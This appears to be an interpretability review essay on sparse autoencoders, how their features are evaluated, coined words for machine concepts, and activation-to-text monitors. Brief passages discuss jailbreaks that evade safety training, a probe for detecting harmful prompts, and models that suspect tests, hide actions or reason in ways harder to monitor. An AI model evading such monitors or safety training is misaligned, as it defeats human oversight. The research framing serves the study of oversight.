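A sparse autoencoder is meant to replace neurons, which often respond to several unrelated things, with a longer list of features that each respond to one thing. The underlying idea is that each text or image in a large collection involves only a few of the many concepts found across the collection.

The encoder turns an activation vector *a* into a list of feature values *f*, usually much longer than *a*:

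*f* = ReLU(*W*_enc(*a* − *b*_dec) + *b*_enc).

Training sets the weights *W* and the constants *b*. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each feature is either inactive or positive. The decoder then uses the feature values to rebuild the activations:

*â* = *W*_dec *f* + *b*_dec.

The columns of *W*_dec form the dictionary. Each column is a direction in activation space, and *â* is a constant plus a weighted sum of the directions whose features are active. Training minimizes

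‖*a* − *â*‖² + λ‖*f*‖₁.

The first term is the error in the rebuilt activations. The second is a penalty that adds up the feature values, which favors using few features, and λ sets its weight. Every direction has length 1, since otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the directions longer and the values smaller.

Suppose the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the constants are zero, and the activations are (1.2, 1.6). The first two directions can rebuild the activations exactly with values of 1.2 and 1.6, which add up to 2.8. The third can do it alone with a value of 2, so using it gives a lower penalty. If (0.6, 0.8) responds to curved beaks, the dictionary has an entry for curved beaks even though nobody labeled them.

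In *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) describe a common variant of the sparse autoencoder that drops the sparsity penalty and keeps only the *K* largest feature values for each input. They also note that early sparse autoencoders, trained on a small language model, had features for Arabic text and for citations in scientific papers.

### Grading features without an answer key

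Nobody has a complete list of the features a large network uses, so researchers can't count how many of them a method found. They usually compare sparse autoencoders by plotting reconstruction error against the number of active features. *What Data Assumptions Come With Your SAE?* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) argues that these plots are not enough to judge how well a method extracts concepts. Most tests that do involve meaning start from concepts somebody chose in advance.

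One such test compares each feature with labeled examples. Suppose 100 photographs in a collection show a curved beak, and a feature is active on 80 photographs, 60 of which are among those 100. Its precision is 60/80, or 75%, and its recall is 60/100, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

which is 0.67 here. A high score doesn't settle what the feature responds to, since, as the audit of bird classifiers found, a model can match attribute labels by recognizing the species.

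This kind of grading is older than the current interest in sparse autoencoders. In *Network Dissection* (2017), Bau, Zhou and colleagues compared the image regions that activated each neuron of a vision network with regions that people had labeled with concepts. A neuron counted as a detector for a concept if the overlap was large enough, so one that responded reliably to something outside the labels did not count.

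The same limit can affect feature names. *Discover-then-Name* (2024) first trains a sparse autoencoder on CLIP's image features, and only then names each learned feature by matching it to a large vocabulary of existing words. A feature with no good match in the vocabulary still gets one of those words.

Another test is to probe a network for known concepts, but this can penalize the network for improving. For example, probes became worse at recovering Stockfish's score for threats from AlphaZero as it got stronger.

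Many researchers now have a language model describe each feature by showing it texts on which the feature is highly active and texts on which it isn't, and asking what the first group has in common. A language model then uses the description to predict where the feature will be active in other texts, and the feature's score depends on how well the predictions match its actual activity. Nobody has to write a list of concepts for this, but a feature with no good English description scores badly whether it is a machine-only concept or noise.

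The average of these scores can also mislead. In a research update from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) describe a deliberately useless dictionary that would score well. Suppose the activations have 1,000 entries and the dictionary has 100,000 features. Of these, 99,000 each respond to one particular pair of words, and the other 1,000 rebuild the activations in a way nobody can describe. If describable features score 1 and the rest score 0, the average is 0.99. The team recommends also weighting each feature by how often it is active, which would sharply lower this dictionary's score.

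### A yardstick built from known attributes

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) made a more careful comparison using one task. The language model GPT-2 Small has to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Tom went to the park, Tom gave a ball to", where the right answer is "Anna". Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that is the right answer, the name that appears twice, and which of the two names comes first.

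The researchers used these attributes to build a dictionary directly. The direction for "the answer is Anna" is the average activation over sentences where that is true, minus the average over all sentences. They estimated the model's activations on a sentence by adding the directions for its three attributes to the overall average. They then tested whether the model could still do the task with the estimated activations, whether swapping one direction for another changed the answer as expected, and whether the features' descriptions fit their effects.

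The researchers ran the same tests on sparse autoencoders. The autoencoders contained interpretable features for the task, and some autoencoders trained on the task's own sentences could edit the attributes about as well as the purpose-built dictionary.

This is fairer than matching a list, because an autoencoder can pass the editing test with directions quite unlike the researchers' own. Makelov and colleagues also worried that concepts meaningful to people might not match the model's computations, so they used attributes that an earlier study had found GPT-2 Small relied on, and checked that these accounted for its behavior. This approach takes a lot of work for each task, and the editing and description tests still don't reward a useful feature unrelated to the three attributes.

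### Six named features and four unnamed ones

Suppose a bird classifier uses ten features, all of which help it tell species apart. Six match entries on a list of named concepts, such as "curved beak", and the other four respond to properties nobody has named. A researcher tests three methods for finding the classifier's features by grading each against the list. Precision is the share of a method's reported features that are on the list, and recall is the share of the list that the method found.

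| Method | What it reports | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The six named features | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| B | All ten useful features | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |
| C | The six named features and four meaningless patterns | 60% | 100% | 0.75 |

Method A gets a perfect score even though it misses four of the ten features, and method B loses a quarter of its score for finding them. Grading on recall alone would remove the penalty, but then all three methods would get 100% and B would get no credit for the four features A missed.

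B and C tie under either rule, and would tie under any other rule that uses only the list. Giving credit for every unlisted feature would help B and C equally. Correcting the bias therefore requires information about the unlisted features beyond their absence from the list.

### Grading against a human hierarchy

Networks can also group concepts differently from how people do. *Abstraction Alignment* (Boggust, Bang et al., 2025) compares a model's uncertainty with a human-written hierarchy of concepts, assuming that a model confuses things it treats as similar. The method adds up the probabilities of related classes to get a probability for each broader category. Its main measure is how much the model's uncertainty falls from each level to the broader one above it. Two other measures show which concepts the model often confuses and which parts of the hierarchy it favors.

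Suppose an image classifier gives one class a probability of 60% and two others 20% each. Its uncertainty, measured as entropy, is 1.37 bits. If all three classes are trees, the category "trees" gets 100% and the uncertainty falls to zero. If the classes are instead shark (60%), whale (20%) and dolphin (20%), the hierarchy puts the shark under fish and the other two under aquatic mammals. The split is then 60/40 and the uncertainty falls only to 0.97 bits, so the model scores much worse than it does with the trees.

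Boggust and colleagues found this case in a classifier trained on small photographs of 100 kinds of things. Most of the model's mistakes did not fit the hierarchy, often because it grouped things by visual properties such as color. But they don't conclude that the model was wrong to group sharks with whales. Gills and blowholes hardly show in such small pictures, so the grouping makes sense for a system that has only the pictures to go on.

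In another test, they used the method to compare the diagnosis labels in a set of hospital records with the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. Four medical experts examined the mismatches. Some came from how people had labeled the records, and others from known problems in the classification, several of which the organization has since addressed. A low score shows only that two ways of grouping things disagree, and it was useful here because experts then worked out which one to change.

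### A test of harmful intent

The best-known negative result for sparse autoencoders came from a test on a known concept. Smith and colleagues trained probes to detect prompts that ask for help with something harmful. They used 4,046 prompts to Google's language model Gemma 2 for training and 3,850 prompts from other sources for testing. Some of the test prompts contained unfamiliar "jailbreaks", wordings meant to get around a model's safety training.

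The team compared an ordinary linear probe, which can use every activation, with sparse probes, which could use only one or a few of the autoencoder's features. They expected the ordinary probe to do better on familiar data but thought the sparse probes might do better on unfamiliar data, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful features is less likely to pick up accidental patterns.

The ordinary probe was nearly perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Probes using a single feature did worse. Those using five or more were nearly perfect on familiar prompts but lost more accuracy than the ordinary probe on unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on conversations helped, but the feature-based probes still did worse than the ordinary one. The team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of these findings and other groups'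 negative results.

The same project also had a small success in finding a flaw in its data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, and the team then found that only the harmless set contained questions. They removed this and similar differences before the main comparison, and this cleanup probably helped the ordinary probe as well. No one had specified a question-mark feature in advance, and the team doubts it would have noticed the problem from linear probes alone, although another group found similar flaws with a simpler method.

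### What the probes tested

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, disputed the interpretation in an exchange with the team. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder, with a clear feature for everything in the activations, might not produce sparse probes that generalize better than ordinary ones. In his view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts. They apparently do not, which is evidence against using interpretability to improve classifiers more than against sparse autoencoders.

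Marks proposed a different test, in which a person reads the features and decides which ones a classifier may use. In earlier work, Marks and others had used this approach to remove the influence of gender from a classifier that predicted people's occupations, without data that isolated gender. Marks conceded that the task was easier than it had seemed, because it later turned out that simply deleting gendered words also worked well.

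The DeepMind researchers replied that harmful intent matters in practice, so a tool that handles it worse than a simple probe has a weakness. They took the gap as a sign that the autoencoder had not found the right concepts. They also stressed that they had changed their priorities because of several failures, not just this one.

One reader of the update suggested that the gap might instead arise because the model has its own concept, which the reader called "schmarmful intent", that has a 0.98 correlation with the benchmark's definition of harmful intent. A sparse probe built on that concept would make mistakes on the benchmark, although its feature might describe the model better. The reader proposed testing whether features predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse a request after reading part of it.

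The two sides' claims are compatible. A monitor for harmful prompts has to detect what people mean by harm, and the simple probe did that better. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the autoencoder found the model's own concepts, since "harmful intent" may not be one of them.

### Concepts as questions and concepts as answers

Peng and colleagues generalize this point. Sparse autoencoders did badly in tasks where the researcher supplies the concept, such as whether a text mentions a basketball player, and did well in tasks where the researcher starts with a question and looks for the concept that answers it.

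Peng and colleagues review a broad set of negative results on autoencoders. In one study of 113 classification tasks, probes using an autoencoder's features did not beat probes using the original activations. In another study, of 500 concepts, four simpler methods detected the concepts better than an autoencoder did, and prompting and further training were both better at making a model write about them. Peng and colleagues think the detection results are unsurprising, because the features come from an imperfect copy of the activations and so contain less information for a probe to use.

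Their main positive example is a method for generating hypotheses, from earlier work led by Movva. To study which headlines get clicks, for instance, it trains a sparse autoencoder on numerical representations of the headlines, selects the features that best predict the number of clicks, and has a language model describe them. The descriptions become hypotheses, such as that headlines about protest get more clicks. The method produced more statistically significant hypotheses than topic models, word counts or asking a language model directly, and human raters found its hypotheses more helpful.

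Other examples concern language models themselves. One model wrote a line of verse ending in "grab it" and then a line ending in "rabbit". Before it began the second line, features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active. This suggested that the model had planned the rhyme, and experiments that changed its activations supported that. In data on which chatbot answers people prefer, features revealed that people often preferred toxic answers.

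A feature used to suggest concepts doesn't have to be reliable. Researchers can label the texts again for that concept and check the hypothesis without the autoencoder. A feature that misses half the headlines about protest would make a poor detector, but it can still suggest the concept, and the new labels will include the headlines it missed.

But Peng and colleagues use "unknown" to mean only that the researcher could not have named the relevant concept beforehand, and they note that it may be familiar once revealed. Protest, rabbits and toxicity are all human-named concepts. The method also defines a concept by its description in ordinary language, so it can discover which familiar concept matters but would miss a feature that has no good description. Its successes are therefore weak evidence that sparse autoencoders can find machine-only concepts.

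Some researchers also doubt that the distinction explains everything. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that results on known concepts are increasingly positive. A DeepMind researcher in the exchange with Marks thought it unclear whether autoencoders generate better hypotheses than methods that use fewer resources and need no access to a model's activations.

### Concepts that the autoencoder misses

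A method that works without a list of known concepts can still favor some concepts over others. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) showed that each kind of sparse autoencoder finds concepts only if the network arranges them in a particular way.

Suppose a network represents temperature along one direction, with cold at 1, lukewarm at 2 and hot at 3. A feature in a standard autoencoder is active on everything to one side of a threshold. It can be active for cold alone or hot alone, but any feature that is active for lukewarm is also active for cold or hot, so lukewarm would have no feature of its own, however useful it was to the network's computation.

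Hindupur and colleagues demonstrated this with artificial clusters of points, each standing for a concept. Standard autoencoders had features with an F1 score of 1 for a cluster that a straight boundary could separate from the rest, but their scores stayed below about 0.5 for a cluster that no straight boundary could.

The variant that keeps the *K* largest values has a different weakness. It uses the same number of features for every input, even though some concepts need more dimensions than others. On five clusters with 6 to 126 dimensions, it captured 80% of a cluster's variation only when *K* exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions.

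They then designed an autoencoder called SpaDE, which responds to how close an activation is to learned reference points and can vary the number of active features. It reached a perfect F1 score on both kinds of cluster and had the most specific features for parts of speech in a small language model and for ten classes of photographs. They don't present it as the best general choice, since it assumes that distance separates concepts, and they tested only mutually exclusive concepts.

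Changing the autoencoder can therefore change which concepts a researcher sees, so failing to find more concepts is poor evidence that a network has no others. But Hindupur and colleagues could show what the standard designs missed only because they already knew the clusters, the parts of speech and the classes.

### Why known concepts are still needed

Dropping known concepts from evaluation would make it too easy to claim discoveries. A dictionary with 100,000 entries will contain some that look strange, and you can't tell from a strange entry whether it is a new concept or a by-product of training. The bottlenecks that worked with random strings as "concepts" and the chess vectors that fit by accident are reasons for caution.

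Researchers can use known concepts to test a method for finding concepts in a network. If a network demonstrably uses "curved beak" and the method can't find it, there is little reason to trust the method's other findings. The test works best when researchers have confirmed that the network uses the concept, as Makelov and colleagues did, because otherwise a failure to find it may be correct. Known concepts also matter for their own sake, and Peng and colleagues grant that someone could reasonably consider detecting and controlling them the more important problem.

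But passing such a check is weak evidence that a method's unlisted features are meaningful. In the example, Method C found all six named features, but its other four were meaningless.

### Prediction and teaching

Testing whether features help on new data can separate B from C, and the test works the same way for named and unnamed features. Suppose a simple classifier for two bird species starts at 50% accuracy, and each useful feature adds 4 percentage points on photographs not used to find the features. A's six features give 74%, B's ten give 90%, and C's ten give 74% because four of them add nothing.

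The hypotheses about headlines passed a test of roughly this kind, since researchers could check them against outcomes. But a feature can predict well and still not be worth having. The question-mark feature would have predicted harmlessness very well on new prompts from the same two sources, but would have failed on harmless prompts written as instructions. The new data should therefore differ from the old enough that accidental correlations no longer hold. If the aim is to understand the network, features should also predict what the network does, as the reader of the DeepMind update proposed.

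A second test that doesn't require a concept to have a name is teachability, or whether a student can learn the concept from examples. This test ruled out nearly all the candidate vectors in the AlphaZero study. A meaningless pattern should fail because the student would find nothing in its examples to generalize. If the student is another network, a further study still has to test whether people can learn the concept.

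### Hiding a concept on purpose

Researchers can also leave a concept they know to be the right answer off the list and see what happens. *Measuring What Matters*, from June 2026, does this with pictures of cartoon robots of two types, Glorps and Drents. A robot's type depends on a rule about its body parts, including whether its feet are pointed or flat.

The robots' feet come in ten varieties, five pointed and five flat. The training pictures include only six of them, and the test pictures include all ten. One concept list contains "foot shape". The other imitates what annotators would write after looking at the training pictures, with a separate entry for each of the six varieties. On that list, a robot with an unfamiliar foot gets a correct "no" for all six entries, which doesn't show whether the foot is pointed or flat.

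| Concept list, with every concept corrected | Robots with familiar feet | Robots with unfamiliar feet |
|---|---|---|
| Includes foot shape | 93% | 91% |
| Six varieties only | 92% | 77% |

After the corrections, the second model would score perfectly on its listed concepts, but it misclassified almost a quarter of the robots with unfamiliar feet. Overall, it was still about 2 points less accurate than a black-box model, which got 88% right. With the complete list, the corrected bottleneck was about 4 points more accurate than the black-box model.

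Three other designs let information from the picture bypass the listed concepts, which might have made up for the missing one, but none of them beat the black-box model either. The most informative failure was that of a concept embedding model. A probe trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the foot shape from the model's concept vectors with 99% accuracy, but probes trained on familiar feet were between 30% and 90% accurate on the unfamiliar ones. The vectors contained the foot shape, but not in a form that a model trained on familiar feet could use. A researcher who ran only the first probe would have concluded that the model had learned the concept.

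The benchmark also shows that two judges can score the same on known concepts but differ in how much their corrections help. A simulated expert and a language model each judged about 80% of the concepts correctly, but the expert's corrections achieved 42% of the improvement that perfect corrections would have brought, and the language model's only 11%. Most of the language model's mistakes were about whether the robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

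A mistaken belief about a known concept can also pass an ordinary check. Robots of both types have knees, so a designer might forbid the model from counting knees as evidence against a type. That constraint lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%, but it reduced the benefit of correcting every concept from about 8 points to 1 or 2.

Cartoon robots are much simpler than real images, and anybody can name the missing concept. The published tests also cover only bottleneck models. A researcher could use the same pictures to check whether a sparse autoencoder finds foot shape without labels for it, and whether it reports other "concepts" that the rule doesn't use.

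### When a missing concept sets known ones at odds

With real data, researchers can't hide a concept they don't know about, so they need some sign that one is missing. In *Concept frustration* (March 2026), Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues look for contradictions among the listed concepts.

They illustrate this with a traveler who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by distance from the North Pole and distance from the South Pole. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but a traveler who dives into the ocean gets closer to both. The two known concepts then seem to contradict each other until the traveler learns the concept of depth.

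To detect this in a network, the researchers train a bottleneck on the known concepts, a sparse autoencoder, and a black-box model for the task. They count two directions as similar if moving the activations along either one changes the black-box model's answer in the same way, averaged over inputs about which the model is unsure. Let *Z* be the similarity between two known concepts, and let *S*₁ and *S*₂ be their similarities to one of the autoencoder's unnamed features. The three are "frustrated" when

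sign(*Z*) ≠ sign(*S*₁ × *S*₂).

If *Z* is −0.6, the known concepts pull in opposite directions. If *S*₁ is −0.7 and *S*₂ is −0.5, both concepts oppose the unnamed feature, which suggests that they pull in the same direction. The product *S*₁*S*₂ is +0.35, so its sign disagrees with that of *Z*, and 0.35 measures the strength of the contradiction. Averaging over inputs is essential because at any single input the model's answer changes along only one direction, so the signs can never disagree.

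A missing concept can do more harm than leaving a gap. For a simplified case with normally distributed concepts, Parisini and colleagues prove that the best possible accuracy using only the known ones is

1/2 + (1/π) arctan √(*R*/*U*),

where *R* is the variation relevant to the answer that the known concepts can account for, and *U* is the rest, including noise. Take one known and one missing concept that matter equally, and set *U* to 1. If the two are unrelated, *R* is 1 and the limit is 75%. If they tend to rise together, with a covariance of 0.5, the known concept partly stands in for the missing one, *R* is 2.25 and the limit is 81%. If one tends to fall as the other rises, with a covariance of −0.5, they partly cancel out, *R* is 0.25 and the limit is 65%. Frustration needs at least two known concepts, but it lowers accuracy mainly through the same kind of cancellation.

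In 600 artificial datasets, bottlenecks were less accurate, both on the task and in predicting the known concepts, when the missing concept contradicted the known ones than when it was unrelated to them or reinforced them. The black-box model did about equally well with contradiction and reinforcement, so the task had not become harder. The frustration score was higher in the contradictory datasets, but a version of the score based on ordinary geometric similarity did not reliably distinguish the contradictory datasets from the others.

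The researchers then tried two real tasks. One was detecting sarcasm in 28,000 headlines, with positive and negative sentiment as the known concepts and emotional intensity as the missing one. The other was telling gulls from terns, with white upperparts and a gull-like shape as the known concepts and a solid wing pattern as the missing one. In both tasks, the frustration between the two known concepts fell when the researchers added the missing one. The evidence is thin, since *p* = 0.0488 in each case, based on ten rounds of training on overlapping data.

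The score can also miss a concept that is unrelated to the known ones, because its absence creates no contradiction even if the task depends on it. The method relies on the autoencoder having a feature for the missing concept, so it can't find concepts the autoencoder overlooks. In both real tasks, the researchers left out a concept they could already name, so no one has yet used the score to find a concept that people lack.

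## New words for concepts that only machines have

When researchers find a feature that fits no familiar concept, they need a way to refer to it before they can study or teach it. Hewitt and colleagues argue that researchers should coin a word for it. They treat interpretability as a problem of communication and propose that people and machines build a shared vocabulary of neologisms. Some of these new words would convey human concepts to machines, and others would convey machine concepts to people.

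### The case against familiar words

The argument's premise is that people and machines divide the world into concepts differently, even where they seem to agree. The odd-one-out experiments and the chess studies give it some support.

It also assumes that a familiar label hides the difference, which was Hewitt and colleagues' objection to the name "sentiment neuron". Marconato and colleagues argue that a person and a machine can communicate through named concepts only if each name means much the same thing to both.

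A new word can also mislead by suggesting a difference that isn't there. That is probably less harmful than using an old word that hides a real difference, because people won't look for a difference they don't suspect. If a new word makes them look and they find none, they can go back to the old word.

The last premise is that successful words have an intermediate level of detail, from the fairly precise "doomscroll" to the looser "vibe". A word for the exact placement of the chairs around one table would almost never be useful, while "thing" applies so widely that it conveys very little. Explanations of networks can also be too detailed or too vague. A complete record of a network's calculations is exact but unusable. Hewitt and colleagues compare it to the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans*, which biologists have mapped in full without gaining a meaningful understanding of how the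 animal works. At the other extreme, the statement that AlphaZero will give up material for a better position may be true, but it is too vague to help anyone control or trust the program.

Researchers can use this standard to judge words but not to find them. In ordinary language, speakers settle whether a word is at the right level by using it or dropping it, and researchers who coin a word for a machine's concept can't know in advance whether people will use it.

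### Training one word and nothing else

A language model begins by turning each token into a list of numbers called its embedding. Hewitt and colleagues add a new token *w* to the vocabulary and give it an embedding *E_w*, which starts out random or as a copy of another word's. They put *w* into ordinary prompts and pair each prompt *x* with two answers, one that shows the concept (*y_c*) and one that does not (*y_r*). Training then looks for

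min over *E_w* of the average of *L*(*x*, *y_c*, *y_r*),

where the loss *L* is small if the model favors *y_c* over *y_r*. All the model's other numbers stay fixed.

Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, tested the method more thoroughly with a loss made of two terms. One rewards the model for making *y_c* more probable relative to *y_r*. The other rewards it for making *y_c* more probable than the original model did:

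−log σ(β log(*p*(*y_c*)/*p*₀(*y_c*))), with σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *p* is the probability with the current embedding, *p*₀ is the original model's probability, and β sets how strongly the ratio affects the term. With β = 1, the term is 0.69 when the two probabilities are equal and 0.41 when the current embedding doubles the probability of the good answer.

Because the model is frozen, it processes prompts without the new word exactly as it did before. An older technique, soft prompting, also trains embeddings but attaches them to every input. A neologism is used within a sentence, so a user can decide when to include it and combine it with other words, as in "*w* but short".

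### Length, variety and "good"

The position paper tested the method on three concepts, using Google's language model Gemma. In the first experiment, the prompts asked for answers of 400 to 600 or 600 to 1,000 words, with the new word replacing "ensure" in "Ensure that the response is...". Gemma's answers to the test questions never met these limits without the new word, but many did with it.

The second word stood for variety. A larger model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, wrote a series of different answers to each question, and training favored each new answer over the one before it. The researchers then had Gemma repeatedly guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing has a 69% chance of hitting a given number within ten tries. Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so its chance was only about 20% even after a hundred tries, close to the 2 in 9 expected from a model that guesses only those two numbers.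 The new word made the guesses much more varied.

Both words convey a human concept to a machine. People already know what length and variety are, so the experiments are evidence about controlling machines, not learning from them.

The third experiment instead trained a new word to stand for "good" by Gemma's own standard. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and training favored its highest-scoring answer over its lowest-scoring one. Asked for an "extremely good" tiramisu recipe, with the new word in place of "good", Gemma produced one in rich, effusive language. Asked for an "extremely not good" one, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. Gemma had never been trained on the negated phrase, but the new word still combined correctly with "not".

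On average, Gemma scored the "extremely good" answers 3.8 out of 5 and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. The difference is in the right direction, but Gemma usually gives a 4, so even the "extremely good" answers averaged slightly below its usual score. Much of the gap may come from bad answers such as refusals. The researchers could also have seen from the scores they had collected for training that Gemma rates refusals poorly.

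### Asking a model to define its new word

In the follow-up study, Hewitt and colleagues trained a separate word for each of seven simple concepts, using 2,100 examples per word and a newer four-billion-parameter Gemma model. They measured how much each word closed the gap between Gemma's ordinary answers and the training examples. For the one-sentence concept, ordinary answers averaged 42.9 sentences and the training examples averaged 1.2, so a word that lowered the average to 1.2 would score 100%.

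They also asked Gemma what the new words meant. The training examples contained answers that showed the concept but no descriptions of it, so it was not obvious that this would work. The researchers asked Gemma twelve open-ended questions, such as what answers of this kind are like, and supplied the opening of each reply so that Gemma would comply. Gemini 2.5 Flash then condensed the replies into a single instruction. Separately, the researchers asked Gemma for synonyms.

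A language model can easily invent a definition, so the researchers checked the definitions with what they call plug-in evaluation. They replaced the new word in the prompt with the description or synonym and measured whether the answers changed in the same way.

| Concept | New word | Description | Best synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
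| One-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusals | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The new words worked well for everything except long answers. They also worked for more complex concepts from AxBench, a benchmark for steering language models. For four of the five, the new word did about as well as describing the concept in the prompt.

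The descriptions did surprisingly well too, but plug-in evaluation measures only whether a description has the intended effect, not whether it is accurate. The description for wrong answers specified random strings of characters, misspellings and cut-off sentences. It produced answers that a judge rated as more wrong than the training examples, so it apparently exaggerated the concept or replaced it with a cruder one. For "like", Hewitt and colleagues suspect that Gemini noticed how often the word appeared in Gemma's replies. If so, the 32% came from Gemini observing the behavior, not from Gemma describing it.

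### "Lack" answers

The strangest result came from the word for one-sentence answers, for which Gemma gave "lack" as a synonym. When the researchers asked Gemma for "a lack answer", the average length fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, about 65% of the way to one sentence. Its version of the tiramisu recipe included the line "Mascarpone. Coffee. Ladyfingers. Repeat." "Lack" also shortened answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had no part in the training, from a median of 37 sentences to 4.

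Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words that change a model's behavior much as the neologism does but seem odd or unrelated to people. For example, asking for an "unrivaled" answer closed 25% of the gap for flattery.

The test of the synonym "lack" compared it with prompts that made no extra request, so some of the shortening could come from asking for any peculiar kind of answer. Testing a set of unrelated words in the same sentence would settle that.

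Some of the synonyms also seem to come from the word whose embedding the training started with. The word for short answers began as a copy of "accurate", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The word for using "like" began as a copy of "single", and its synonyms included "solitary", "lone" and "isolated". "Precise" did shorten answers, closing 48% of the gap, but Gemma may have proposed it because of the starting word rather than what the new word means after training. Training the same concept from several starting words and comparing the synonyms would help distinguish these explanations.

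### Whether models will converge on human concepts

One objection to the proposal is that new words will become unnecessary as models improve. Language models have gone from writing barely coherent paragraphs to writing poetry and working code, and their concepts seem to overlap more with ours than they used to. If that continues, larger models will end up with human concepts.

Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap will widen again once machines surpass people. They add that models still respond to things that mean nothing to people. For example, a single meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change an answer or get around a model's safety training.

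The first point is a prediction that depends on whether superhuman performance comes from new concepts or from better use of old ones, which the chess studies left open. The second point is sound, but an odd sensitivity isn't necessarily a concept in Kim's sense, because it may not help with any task. The more direct evidence also counts against easy convergence. Gemini 2.5 Pro's similarity judgments did not fully match people's, despite its greater general ability, and AlphaZero's activations matched one human formula less closely as the program improved.

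"Lack" complicates the objection in another way. If the result holds up, two models share a meaning for the word that people don't, so models can converge on concepts that differ from ours. Both models come from the same company, so a test on models from other developers would be more convincing.

### Whether long descriptions are enough

The more serious objection is that existing words suffice. People often extend what they know by combining words they already have, and they could describe a machine's concept the same way, though it might take a paragraph rather than a single word like "beak".

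Hewitt and colleagues largely grant this, but reply that long descriptions are clumsy. They ask readers to imagine having to describe a house every time instead of using the word "house". A short word can also combine with others, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse".

That is a good argument for convenience, but it gives up the stronger claim in the paper's title, *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*. The follow-up study also gives the objection some support. Excluding the "like" concept, the descriptions closed 92% of the gap on average and the new words closed 90%. But all seven concepts were familiar, so English could be expected to describe them. The objection still needs evidence from concepts people did not choose in advance.

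The natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe whatever is in an activation without a list of concepts to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that they use ordinary English in place of the dictionary that a sparse autoencoder learns, so nobody has to label the entries afterward.

The first network, the verbalizer, receives the activation where a word's embedding would normally go, as if the activation were a new word to define. An untrained copy of the language model produced nonsense when given such an input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both networks on summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text leading up to each activation. After this, the rebuilt activations accounted for 30 to 40 percent of the variation in the originals. Further training, which rewarded descriptions that led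 to better reconstructions, roughly doubled that share.

Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* explains that descriptions are judged by reconstruction because nobody knows what an activation really encodes, so the descriptions can't be checked against the truth. The training goal requires only that a second network can rebuild the activation from the description. It doesn't require the text to mean the same thing to a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that initial training on summaries and a penalty for drifting from normal text were enough to keep the descriptions readable. Even so, if "lack" can mean "brief" to a model, a readable sentence could carry a meaning that its human readers miss.

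Researchers can test whether the words mean what they seem to by editing them. When Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its activations mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They then had the second network turn both versions into activations and steered the model along the difference between them. About half the time, the new line ended in a way that fit the edit, most often in "mouse" or "house". So ordinary words can steer a model as well as describe it, though not reliably.

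These descriptions may also contain information that the models did not write down. References to a possible test are more common when the model is being tested, and less common after researchers rewrite the test to look more realistic. The researchers can't check the descriptions against what the model represents, but this pattern is what one would expect if they reflected something real in the model.

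Even when the descriptions invent details, their general theme is usually right, and a claim that recurs across neighboring tokens is more likely to be true. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) also finds that such explanations can be incomplete or false, and tries to reduce the errors by splitting the work into two stages. With this approach, a four-billion-parameter model decoded larger models' activations better than verbalizers matched to those models did.

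Other tools give up some of this freedom to make their output easier to check:

- *LatentQA* trains a language model to answer open-ended questions about activations. It learns from question-and-answer pairs that researchers generate, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that such methods can train only on activations whose contents somebody already knows.
- *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by how well a direction derived from each phrase matches the activation. It then swaps in a different activation to see whether the ranking changes as it should.
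- Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improve a method that reads out the concepts at a model's intermediate layers as tokens. The original version averages, over many positions in a text, how small changes in the activations affect what comes later. The new one groups similar activations, mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts, and more reliably finds the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

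Discarding poor readouts makes sense if they are noise, but a concept with no English word would presumably also give a poor readout. The phrase-ranking method has a similar limit because it can only rank phrases that someone or something has proposed. None of these tools is likely to show when English lacks a word for a concept.

Demand for tools that translate a model's activations into text is growing. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey's update describes translating activations into text as tractable, and Anthropic already runs monitors based on it, but the team doesn't yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defense.

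For everyday oversight, then, existing words are more useful than new ones, because most of what overseers currently look for, such as a model suspecting a test or hiding an action, can already be described well in English. English may not work as well for concepts that only machines have (M−H), where a fluent paragraph could just restate the familiar label at greater length.

### Whether the word has taught anyone anything

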